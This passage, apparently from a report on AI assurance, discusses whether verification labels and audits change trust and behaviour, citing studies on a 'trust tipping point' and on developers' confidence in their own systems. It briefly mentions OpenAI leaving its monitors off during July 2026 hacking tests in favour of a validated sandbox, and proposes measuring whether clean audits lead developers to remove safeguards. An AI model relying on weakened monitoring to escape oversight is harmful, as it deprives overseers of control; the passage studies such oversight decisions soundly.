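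*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) raises the possibility that a mathematical check of investment software might change how people invest without changing how much they say they trust it. A survey of trust could then miss the change in behaviour. The paper's review of earlier work describes mixed results, with labels having no effect on trust in some studies. It also describes a "trust tipping point", below which a label can raise trust in a system and above which it adds nothing. If trust works this way, it is a poor guide to quality, because labels help the less trustworthy systems most.

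None of these experiments measured how AI developers or regulators behave. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) draws on interviews with people who work with AI, and reports that developers tend to trust the systems they build. A certificate might have little effect on people who are already confident, or it might help them persuade a doubtful colleague.

Real decisions are hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI left its monitors off during the July 2026 hacking tests and relied on a sandbox it had validated, but it might have left them off even with a sandbox it trusted less. To find out whether reassurance changes behavior, researchers could compare similar models that were audited at different times, and check whether developers brought launches forward, removed safeguards or gave the models more access after a clean report. They could also count how often regulators inspect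 a company before and after it passes.
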